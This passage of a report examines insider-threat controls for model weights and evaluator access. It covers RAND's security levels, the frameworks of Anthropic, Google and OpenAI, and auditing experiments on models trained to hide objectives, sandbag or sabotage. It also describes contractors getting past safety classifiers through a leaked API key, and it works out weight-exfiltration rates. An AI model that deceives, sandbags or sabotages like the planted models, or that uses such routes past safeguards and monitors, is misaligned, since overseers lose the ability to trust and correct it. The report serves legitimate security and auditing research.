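The extra staff time depends heavily on the version of the rule. Suppose a laboratory's staff spend 1,000 hours a month at the bench, and for 100 of those hours only one person is in the room. A dedicated observer would add 1,000 hours of staff time. A rule against working alone would add at most 100, and fewer if people rearranged their schedules. Complaints about the extra staff time therefore apply mainly to requiring a dedicated observer.

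*Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule on BioSafety Level 4 Laboratory* (LeDuc, Holbrook and colleagues, 2009) reports that the directors of the major American laboratories in the highest safety category (BSL-4) opposed a dedicated observer on safety grounds. They thought the worker would feel pressure to hurry, and that interruptions and stress make mistakes more likely. The observer would also spend hours near lethal viruses with no other reason to be there. The directors preferred cameras, which allow monitoring from outside and leave a record. They did want two people present for handling monkeys, working on ladders, moving heavy objects and training new staff.

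These directors know the work best, but they would have had to pay for the observers, and they relied on general research on human error and did not compare accident rates under the two systems. At the NSABB's public meeting, speakers from places that already had some form of the rule said it took a lot of staff time and would be hard for smaller laboratories to run with few people. However, the Southern Research Institute used a two-person rule at a Maryland laboratory with about 30 staff, according to The Scientist's *How to fix biosecurity?*.

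The rules can also prevent research, which is a less visible harm. If a vaccine study takes longer because two people must be free at once, or if a university stops working with select agents, the public may lose protection against natural outbreaks as well as attacks. *Historical Case Studies for Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, 2018) examines such indirect effects on vaccine development and disease monitoring. In 2009 the National Research Council could only list this as something worth studying, so neither side of the debate knew how much research the rules had prevented.

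The council recommended that nobody work alone where a risk assessment showed that a second person was needed, though that person could be outside the room if they could communicate and arrange a rescue. It considered this a safety measure that helped security only indirectly. For security, it thought laboratories should control and record who enters. The NSABB's later *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility* takes a similar view, leaving local institutions to decide on both cameras and two-person rules after assessing the risks.

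### What a second person would have had to notice

The council's main doubt about the two-person rule's value for security was that a thief needs very little material. A single microbe can start a new culture, so a scientist could take an invisible amount from a vial without being noticed by an honest, fully trained colleague who was watching carefully. Counting the vials afterwards would not reveal the theft, because none would be missing.

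That is a good argument about theft, but the letters required more. By the FBI's account, Ivins had to grow, purify and dry the spores and load them into envelopes, which took many hours and specialised equipment. The Department of Justice notes that treaties forbid drying anthrax and that anyone who saw it would have been alarmed. A colleague who understood ordinary anthrax work would easily have noticed it. If the FBI is right about how he did it, a rule against working alone at night would probably have forced him to find another place or give up.

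A commercial laboratory in the Midwest shows how this might have worked. Ivins had sent it some of RMR-1029 in the spring of 2001. Its researchers worked side by side during the day and billed every minute to a contract. They stayed late on only four nights, with at least two people in the suite each time and different people each night. These records helped the FBI rule the laboratory out. Because the people changed each night, a wrongdoer would also have needed several willing partners.

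An effective second person has to know how the work should be done and which departures matter, and has to be free to object. Ivins's technicians worked for him, and the NSABB warned that students and junior researchers may hesitate to report a senior scientist. A technician who needs a reference from her supervisor can't be relied on to check him, even if she understands the work well.

The first of these requirements is unusually difficult to meet in model testing. An evaluator who tests a reduced-safeguard model for biological risks may spend the day asking it for dangerous instructions. A colleague without biological training would find every request alarming and could not tell which ones went beyond the test. It would help to have a written test plan, approved in advance by another biologist, that the colleague or a later reviewer could compare with the transcripts. The directors' objection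 about hurried work has less force here, because a reviewer can read the transcripts the next day instead of watching the evaluator work.

Copying model weights is easier to judge because the approver doesn't have to understand the model. She mainly needs to know where the copy is going, who controls the destination and whether the work could be done without a copy. Copying weights, like taking a sample of a microbe, leaves the original in place, so checking that the original is still there won't reveal a theft. But a thief has to move a very large amount of data, because a tiny fragment of the weights is of little use, unlike a single spore, which can grow into a new stock. The second person has to act before the copy leaves, since a transcript review would come too late.

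Sandboxes require more expertise. An approver who cannot trace the network connections herself can only confirm that the engineer has filled in the form.

### Why more checkers can mean less checking

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects mistakes that organisations have made about trusted staff. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, point out that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They infer that insiders were probably behind the other thefts too, because nobody noticed that the material was missing.

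They warn managers against believing that serious betrayal happens only in other organisations, that background checks will prevent it, or that staff follow security rules as written. They also warn against assuming that colleagues will read warning signs correctly. In Ivins's case, a psychiatrist had called him homicidal well before the last weeks of his life, according to court papers cited by the Department of Justice. The National Research Council found that most insiders give some sign before they act, but that people without training tend to miss it. This is a reason to teach evaluators what to report and to whom, and to make reporting safe enough that people under strain will also report themselves.

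They also warn that insiders do conspire, which applies directly to two-person control. In 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards shot her together. NIST advises rotating approvers to make such conspiracies harder to arrange.

Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards can make a nuclear site less secure. Each new guard is another possible insider threat, with keys and knowledge of the defences. Guards may also pay less attention when they expect others to be watching, and managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

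Adding a second approver can make checks less reliable if it makes each person less attentive. Suppose one approver, who knows that she alone is responsible, catches 90% of improper requests to copy weights. Two equally careful approvers, working independently and each able to refuse, would catch 99%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 60%, together they catch 84%, which is worse than one careful person. In this example, two approvers do better than one only if each catches more than about 68%.

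Managers can give the two approvers different checks, so that one confirms that the evaluator needs the copy and the other inspects the machine that will receive it. Neither can then assume that the other has done her part. Managers can also occasionally submit improper requests to measure how often the approvers refuse them. Sagan's point about extra insiders needs a different remedy, which is to let approvers only approve or refuse requests. An approver with only that power adds much less risk than one who can also make copies herself.

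## How AI companies restrict staff access to model weights

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes of storage, so their owner has a chance to detect or block an attempt to copy them off its systems. In 2024 RAND based a security plan on this, and some leading AI companies have since adopted its terminology.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights. Many need no help from staff, such as exploiting unpatched software. In others, an attacker bribes or blackmails an employee, gets an accomplice hired, or uses access that the company has approved. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. The experts disagreed about how feasible many of the rarer attacks are, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

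### RAND's five security levels

RAND proposed five levels of security and defined each by the attackers it should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who can reach the weights | Storage | Approval and insider measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Relevant groups of employees | Encrypted, mostly with a cloud provider | Access log and basic training |
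| 2 | Professionals who seize easy chances | Relevant employees, including the whole development team | Servers only, with checks for stray copies | A log that nobody can edit |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | At most 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the kind of access | A few centrally managed places | Approval by several people and an insider-threat programme |
| 4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | As Level 3, through specialised hardware | Isolated, with hardware limits on output | A stronger insider programme and occasional integrity tests of staff |
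| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Only people under supervision | A fully disconnected network, except for models in public use | Protection equal to that for top-secret material |

The biggest change for staff comes between Levels 2 and 3. RAND did not design Level 2 to stop insiders, and it calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

At Level 3, nobody has permanent access to the weights, so employees have to renew their permissions. Security staff review sensitive actions before they happen, and at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. Only 20 people can make a full copy of the weights, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

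The experts disagreed most about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought that cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. They also disagreed more about the higher security levels than the lower ones. Some thought Level 3 would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach Level 5.

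### How staff can study weights they cannot take

To address the dispute over how many people should have access, RAND proposes letting people use the weights without being able to extract them. At Level 3, it gives security teams three ways to do this.

Staff may reach the weights only through functions that the security team has reviewed. A researcher training the model further can send data through it and return corrections without seeing the weights. The review has to be thorough because even a function that reads out a single weight lets someone copy the whole model by running it enough times.

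A company can also let researchers run any code on a secure server and limit how much data comes out. RAND's example is a server that releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is 0.35% of a one-terabyte model. Up to 100 people could have this kind of access.

RAND suggests a room with an isolated network for work that needs unrestricted use of the weights. Researchers can't bring devices into the room or take them out. RAND would allow this for up to 50 people, and says it is costly and hard to scale.

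RAND also describes a looser version of the output limit, in which perhaps 50 approved researchers each have a quota of one gigabyte a month. One researcher using the whole quota would need about 83 years to extract a one-terabyte model, and all 50 together would need 20 months. But compressed weights often work nearly as well as the originals, and part of a model may be dangerous enough, so RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the full size. One researcher could extract that much in about eight years, and all 50 accounts could do it in two months. The quota therefore protects well against one dishonest researcher, but much less well against an intruder who takes over the company's login system and controls every account.

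None of these rules is specific to evaluators. Under RAND's rules, access depends on the type of work, so an evaluator who studies a model's internals faces the same limits as any other researcher. RAND notes that much of the popular software for this work gives users full access to the weights and so does not meet Level 3. An evaluation team that relies on such software would have to rebuild its tools or work in the isolated room. Researchers have begun to test experimentally how much evaluators would lose without access to the weights.

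Level 3 also creates a difficulty for evaluators who never handle the weights directly. RAND says that sufficiently capable models should have no separate interface that avoids the usual monitoring and limits. Those limits include blocking the dangerous questions that an evaluator of biological risks has to ask. A developer could resolve this by turning off the blocking for the evaluator's account while keeping the monitoring, logs and output cap.

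### Ideas that staff carry in their heads

Output limits help protect model weights because weights are so large, but they do little to protect the ideas behind a model, which can be small enough to remember. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applies RAND's method to these "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. An employee can give an insight away in a few lines of code or a short conversation, and a visitor can read one off a screen.

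RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people know a complete insight and each person learns only what the job requires. It proposes five levels here too. The first two mostly extend ordinary company security, and the third adds formal classification and controls on insider risk. At the top two levels, staff might have to work in isolated buildings, undergo intensive vetting and accept limits on travel and remote work. RAND leaves each company to decide which insights need that much protection.

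Evaluators often need to know what a model can do more than how the developer built it, so a company can withhold many training methods from them without hindering their work much. Sometimes, though, they need to know the method. For example, if the developer trained a model on questions like those in a test, an evaluator who does not know this may mistake a high score for real ability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) narrowed the company's promise to share its risk reports with staff. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises the complete version to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest. Anthropic explains that some facts that matter for assessing risk may be too sensitive to share so widely. Employees who have the complete version can check whether the redactions hide something important,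 but an evaluator who lacks it may not know what to ask them.

### What insiders have taken so far

The public cases suggest that companies have lost weights mainly by handing out copies. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. The customer already had a copy, so the leaker did not have to get past Mistral's security. Neither company could get its model back. A developer that sends weights to an outside evaluator takes the same risk, because it then depends on the evaluator's security.

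The known cases inside companies mostly involve technical knowledge. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The case concerned the design of the computing system in Google's AI data centres, not model weights. Ding had legitimate access to confidential files about the system's chips and software. According to prosecutors, he pasted the contents into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid detection. Prosecutors also said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while he was in China, so the entry records showed him at work.

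xAI, the maker of the Grok models, sued a former engineer in federal court in California in August 2025. It accused him of copying confidential files about Grok to his own devices before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The engineer had worked on Grok, and xAI's public accusations centred on trade secrets about the technology, with no claim that he had walked off with the weights. A judge soon granted a temporary restraining order, which limits what a person may do while a case goes on and does not decide whether the accusations are true.

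The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports another incident, in which a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key and then used Anthropic's models for things outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks in the spring of 2026. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological misuse. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. The incident didn't involve secrets about how a model works, and nobody took weights or customer data.

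That incident is closest to an evaluator's position because the contractors reached a reduced-safeguard model through an account. Anthropic could end the misuse as soon as it learned of it. But its own monitoring had not flagged the misuse in the preceding weeks, and someone can copy down a dangerous answer in a few minutes.

### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI promise

All three companies publish frameworks that require stronger security as their models become more capable.

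| Company | Framework | Main rule on insiders | Treatment of evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Recommends limits on every insider, including the chief executive, once AI can automate research | No separate rule on weights |
| Google | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Adds insider measures to RAND's Level 2 for models with dangerous abilities | No separate rule on weights |
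| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025, with a rewrite under way in August 2026 | Requires security controls once a model reaches "High" capability | The model's capability triggers the controls, whatever a person's job |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is the most explicit about drawing on RAND's security levels. For models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's Level 2. The additions may include a dedicated insider-risk team and background checks for staff with sensitive access. If AI has substantially sped up AI development, Google recommends Level 3, which may include measures to stop anyone from accessing the weights alone. It recommends Level 4 for a model that could replace any of Google's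 own teams working on AI capabilities.

Google adopts RAND's goals for each security level but not the specific measures. RAND allows this because it offered the measures as guidance, not as a standard. But a company can therefore describe its security as "Level 3" without disclosing whether 20 or 200 people can copy the weights. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new insider measures but finds the governance section thin. It also notes that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

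Google also distinguishes theft by insiders from misuse by insiders. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to stop employees from misusing a model for weapons or cyberattacks, and plans no further measures for now. That judgement most needs checking when staff test models with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each category of dangerous ability, such as biology and cyberattacks. According to a critic's summary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High triggers security controls in every category, but OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began revising the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold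 for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists sandboxing and close monitoring among its safeguards, some of which the company changed after a test environment failed in July.

Anthropic's recommendations go furthest. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that developers show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. Developers would have to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products, which include many of the tools evaluators use. They would also need rules and monitoring that the chief executive and the most privileged engineers could not bypass. Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to following this recommendation.

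Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and other AI systems. It describes such plans as public goals rather than firm commitments. This kind of monitoring can catch a theft of model weights early, but it doesn't stop an authorised person from starting one.

Anthropic's rules mention evaluators mainly in connection with safeguards. In October 2024 the company decided that models used for safety testing don't need the same safeguards as public products, as long as it controls access to them and monitors their use. In plans published at the same time, and still listed by Anthropic (2026), it said it would vet partners who needed weaker safeguards for their trustworthiness and the value of their work. The plans for weights made no exception for testers. All researchers would get tools that work without direct access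 to the weights, and anyone who needed more access would have to give a reason, get another employee's approval and accept temporary permissions. Anthropic called these plans non-binding.

### The dispute over "sophisticated insiders"

Until February 2026, Anthropic based its security standards on "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs). The ASL-3 security standard was meant to protect model weights from most attackers. At first, the only employees it did not aim to stop were highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, about a week before first applying ASL-3 to a model, Anthropic widened this exception to all "sophisticated insiders" and anyone compromised by a state.

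Anthropic defined a "sophisticated insider" by access, not skill, as anyone who had persistent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access to them. A junior engineer with an ordinary login to those systems would count. The standard still had to protect the weights from employees outside this group, including a highly skilled hacker in the finance department.

Critics, including Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that the exclusion could cover a large share of the staff. Anthropic had not said how many people could get such access or exactly what counted as a system that processes weights, so the exclusion could have covered ten people or most of its researchers. Evaluators who study a model's internals would probably be excluded, though they are among the people best placed to take the weights.

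Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. For biological and chemical weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that the few employees who could steal the model added little to the risk. For models that can do AI research, it was more worried about the model sabotaging work inside the company, which could happen without anyone stealing the model.

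Anthropic may be right that a jailbreak is more likely than theft. But the small number of possible thieves is a weak reason for leaving them out, because one thief can supply any number of users. Whoever posted Meta's model online in 2023 made it available to anyone. The argument is stronger for a thief who keeps the weights or sells them to a single buyer.

The debate later turned to the companies that own the data centres where Anthropic runs its models. Their technicians and executives might have physical access to the machines, though Anthropic had never authorised them to use the weights. On one reading of the policy, they were part of an outside environment rather than insiders, and Anthropic had to document how its models met the standard there. An Anthropic employee replied that the standard did cover such people and thought the company was highly protected against them, but admitted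 not knowing every detail of how Anthropic had checked its partners' security. The employee added that leaving an attacker outside the standard did not mean Anthropic would ignore a theft by that person.

A company can protect itself from people its security standard doesn't cover. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it said that two people had to authorise access to the weights, and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them. Both measures hinder the insiders its standard doesn't cover. But an outside reader cannot hold Anthropic to stopping those insiders, because it could drop either measure, or let it weaken, and still meet the standard as written.

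Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced fixed lists of future controls with a duty to explain in regular reports why the risks are acceptable. The company still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

### What European and Californian rules require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that companies sign to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its Safety and Security chapter is more specific about staff than most company frameworks. Signatories must keep a register of everywhere they store unreleased weights, authorise each person and program that can reach the weights, and review those permissions at least every six months. They must also limit how many people can reach the weights without a hardened interface, which is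 close to RAND's approach, though the Code sets no number. Finally, they must run background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to the weights or to the systems that control that access. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same result.

The Code has separate rules for evaluators. Testing teams, inside or outside the company, should get enough access to do the work properly. Depending on the test, that may include the model's internal calculations, its reasoning traces or the version with the fewest safeguards. The company has to consider the security risks of this access and protect against them. These rules don't require the company to hand over a copy of the weights, so a signatory can meet both sets of rules by letting evaluators inspect the model on the company's own machines.

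California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. But the law doesn't limit how many people may have access or require two people to approve a copy. Developers must also report to what extent they used outside evaluators, although SB 53 gives those evaluators no right to any particular access.

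The two sets of rules also differ on when a company must report stolen weights. The Code requires a company to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within days. SB 53 treats stolen weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft leads to death or injury. If an employee secretly copied a model and nobody was hurt, the developer might have to tell the AI Office but not the California authorities.

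Companies have started to write documents for these rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit both. METR (2025) drafted a template that any developer can copy, based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53. METR warned that it does not believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

SB 53 may help evaluators most by protecting whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. The law requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, so an evaluator who finds that colleagues can copy weights in ways the framework forbids can report this to the state, and the company is not allowed to punish her for it.

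## Experiments on what evaluators can find with and without model weights

Withholding model weights from evaluators reduces safety if it makes them miss dangers they would have found with a copy. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that evaluators who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss serious flaws. They wanted auditors to be able to inspect a model's internals, train it further and learn how the developer built it, including what data the developer used. They also thought developers could provide much of this without handing over the weights.

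Researchers have since tested parts of this argument by planting a flaw in a model and asking people or AI agents to find it.

### A model with a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known of these tests in 2025. They wrote documents describing 52 fictional biases of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of a human judge. One such bias was a preference for any recipe that includes chocolate. They trained a version of Claude on these documents, then trained it to exploit most of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited five biases that were described in the documents but left out of the second stage of training, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model.

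Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams with the weights and sample training data all uncovered the objective. The fourth team could use the model only through an API and failed despite extensive efforts. Marks said audits like these took teams of people "a few days". In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a reader's notes on the study, chrisg777 adds that only two teams could use sparse autoencoders. These tools split a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which match a recognisable idea.

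| Team | Weights | Training data | Sparse autoencoders | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No | No |

An auditor could take a lasagne recipe with unwanted chocolate, suppress one feature in the model at a time and see whether the chocolate disappeared. The United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives* explains that auditors used such features to find the training documents about biases, sometimes after a search of the documents had failed. In other cases a semantic search, which looks for passages by meaning instead of exact wording, worked as well.

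The training data was unusually revealing because some of it described the biases in plain words. Team 3 succeeded without sparse autoencoders, so it may have needed little beyond the data. A developer can let evaluators search training data without giving them the weights. But no team had only the data or only the weights, so the game can't show how much each contributed.

Four teams is also a very small sample. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the API team would still have had a one-in-four chance of being that team. The game included no harmless models, as Taylor and Bloom, two researchers behind a later British game, point out in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*. The earlier game therefore did not measure how often auditors would wrongly flag a harmless model.

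### Later attempts on the same puzzle

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, so Anthropic had them play the same game and gave them chat, a search of the training data and tools for reading the model's internals. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in only 13% of attempts. It tended to settle on an early idea and neglect others. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic found that both the internal tools and the data search were key to winning, which supports Casper and colleagues' view that auditors need information about training as well as the model itself. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse at other games of this kind.

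Black-box methods might still have worked on this model, even though the API team failed. Two such methods make the model write in a role other than the assistant's. In one, it writes the user's next message, and in the other it completes a third-person description of the assistant. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the original study these methods revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples respectively. At the higher rate, an evaluator who collected 20 samples would have a 91% chance of getting at least one leak, though she would still have to recognise it. She would not need the weights, but she would need an interface that lets her control the raw text the model continues, which ordinary chat interfaces don't allow.

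Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, to pursue the same objective and resist questioning. Both methods then revealed almost nothing. A ready-made sparse autoencoder did contain a feature that became active when the model exploited a bias, but the feature also responded to chemistry and technology. The researchers ran no auditing game, so they don't know whether it would have helped a team.

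*Diff Mining* (2026) got further with this replica by comparing the probabilities of possible next words before and after the extra training. The differences highlighted words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language) and pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. The comparison requires output probabilities from two versions of a model. A developer that already lets evaluators test several snapshots could supply them without sharing the weights or the training documents.

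### Models that hide what they can do

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities must also watch for sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and its partners staged a game to study this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models for another to investigate. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger, which let the organisers confirm that these models could do better. The other three were harmless, though two had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

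The investigators received the weights of all five models. In the first phase, which lasted 160 person-hours, they could read transcripts, vary the prompts and inspect internal activity, but not train the models. They then had 80 more person-hours in which they could train them. They classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while guessing by coin toss would get 2.5 right on average.

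After the first phase, the investigators thought each harmless model was more than 90% likely to be sandbagging. One of these was a padded copy of the trusted model they were using for comparison. In their report, they called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed".

| Method | What it revealed | Where it misled |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts (black-box) | Repeated tool failures by Oak, nothing suspicious about Cedar | Harmless models often looked guilty |
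| Varying prompts (black-box) | An 8-point gain for Oak on hacking tasks | Some harmless models gained more than Cedar |
| Deception probes (white-box) | Raised scores for Cedar on many tests | Double negatives set them off, and they failed on Oak |
| Training on one solution from the same test | Full ability in both sandbagging models | A harmless model gained 10 points on a science test |
| Training on a solution from another test | A 17-point gain for Cedar on hacking tasks | No such gain for Oak |
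| Training the model not to refuse | No gains | Scores on most tests fell |

Black-box methods failed on Cedar because its makers had trained it to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. In an earlier, easier trial game, the investigators identified one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

Training access helped the investigators catch Cedar, and they raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. But it also led them to drop their correct suspicion of Oak. Oak was hiding ability only on the hacking tasks. The investigators trained it on reasoning and coding examples, saw no effect on the hacking tasks, and ran out of time to try a hacking example. When the researchers trained Oak on one after the game, its score rose by about 35 points, although the trigger alone raised it by only 13.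 The size of a gain from training is therefore a poor measure of how much ability a model was hiding.

The researchers think the team would probably have caught Oak and cleared one of the harmless models too if it had had more time. Taylor and Bloom would also have preferred a separate team for each kind of access, because the same people worked in both phases and carried their wrong beliefs from the first into the second.

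The investigators made their first-phase mistakes even though they had the weights. Their results improved after the rules let them train the models, which a developer can allow on its own machines. The game supports Casper and colleagues' claims that tests of outputs can miss a well-hidden ability and that further training can expose it. It also suggests that evaluators may not need to identify sandbagging if their purpose is to learn how dangerous a model could be, because training can bring out the model's full ability whether the model was hiding it or had never shown it.

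That conclusion depends on how closely the planted behaviour resembles real sandbagging. A trigger may be easier to override than a model's own decision to hold back. But a model making that decision might have to reason about when to hold back, which could leave evidence in its reasoning traces. The AI Security Institute warns in its summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, that the promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

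### When black-box tools found more

White-box tools did worse in a much larger comparison. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a hidden preference for Russia's interests, across 56 models. An AI agent tried to find the behaviours with 13 sets of tools, running each combination of model and tool set 16 times, for a total of more than 11,000 attempts. An attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

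With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box, with success rates between 51.6% and 58.0%. They made the model continue raw text, write the user's next message or start its answer with chosen words, while a second AI model wrote a wide variety of prompts. When the agent had to write those prompts itself, the same methods did no better than chat. The improvement therefore came from more and better prompts, with no deeper access to the model.

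White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models with stronger training against confession, they did slightly worse than chat. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. No white-box tool helped expose it, but making the model write users' messages did so in 29 of 32 attempts on two of the models, because the imagined users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

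AuditBench did not let the investigator train the models, the method that had worked best for AISI, or search the training data. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it often failed to draw the right conclusion from its tools' results. A human expert or a stronger agent might learn more from the models' internals. Some of the planted behaviours may also be faint. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only 7 clearly showed their planted behaviour by criteria set in advance. Those 13 were built on a smaller model than the one used for AuditBench's main results, so the problem may be less serious in those results.

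A skilled person reading transcripts can also detect a saboteur without access to the model's internals if the model makes little effort to hide. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who read the most suspicious ones identified all five models correctly within two hours. The tester itself flagged only one saboteur in its reports. However, none of the saboteurs had been trained to conceal themselves, and one described its hidden goal in its reasoning.

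Hints about what to look for may matter as much to auditors as their tools. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) found that successful audits of language models needed hints about the hidden behaviour, whether or not the auditors had the weights. Casper and colleagues' case is therefore strongest for training access and for information about how the developer built the model. The later experiments do not support a general rule that auditors find more when they can see a model's internals.

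### What three methods need from the developer

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call access "de facto white-box" if evaluators can indirectly run any process on a model without copying its weights. Whether this access is enough depends on the evaluation method.

**Fine-tuning to bring out hidden ability.** Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. The evaluator chooses a test on which the model seems weak and gets one correct solution from a person or another model. She trains the model on that solution many times, saves versions along the way, and runs the test on each. If scores rise sharply on problems that the solution did not cover, the model probably had the ability already, because one example can teach only a limited amount. To learn how large a gain is normal, she repeats the process on a model she trusts.

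The results depend on the choice of test. In AISI's game, almost every model became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after training on one winning game, because the computer opponent always played the same moves and the model only had to repeat the moves from that game. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no correct solution to train on.

A remote service can supply all of this. The evaluator uploads the solution, and the developer trains the model and keeps the altered weights on its own machines. The service would have to let her choose how much to train the model and test the saved versions. It would also have to accept dangerous material, because a filter that blocked example attack code would prevent the test she needs to run.

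**Reading internal activations.** As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe turns such a list, *h*, into a single score:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *w* is a list of coefficients, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. AISI's investigators found these values by telling each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, giving it true or false statements, and fitting the probe to tell the two characters apart. They then used the probe to score each model's test answers and compared these scores with those from ordinary conversations. One harmless model looked deceptive when compared with a small set of conversations, but the difference vanished with a larger and more varied set.

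An evaluator can look for awareness of testing by fitting a probe to distinguish tests from real use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes this and treats accuracy reliably above chance as evidence that the model has access to the difference. The evaluator still has to rule out that the probe is only detecting prompt style, and the result doesn't show that the model acts on the difference.

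A remote service can run the probe and return only the scores, which also keeps outgoing data small. Suppose a layer produces 8,000 numbers per word and each takes two bytes. Under RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, an evaluator could receive the activations for only 25 words an hour. If the server sent only a two-byte score per word, she could receive scores for 200,000 words an hour.

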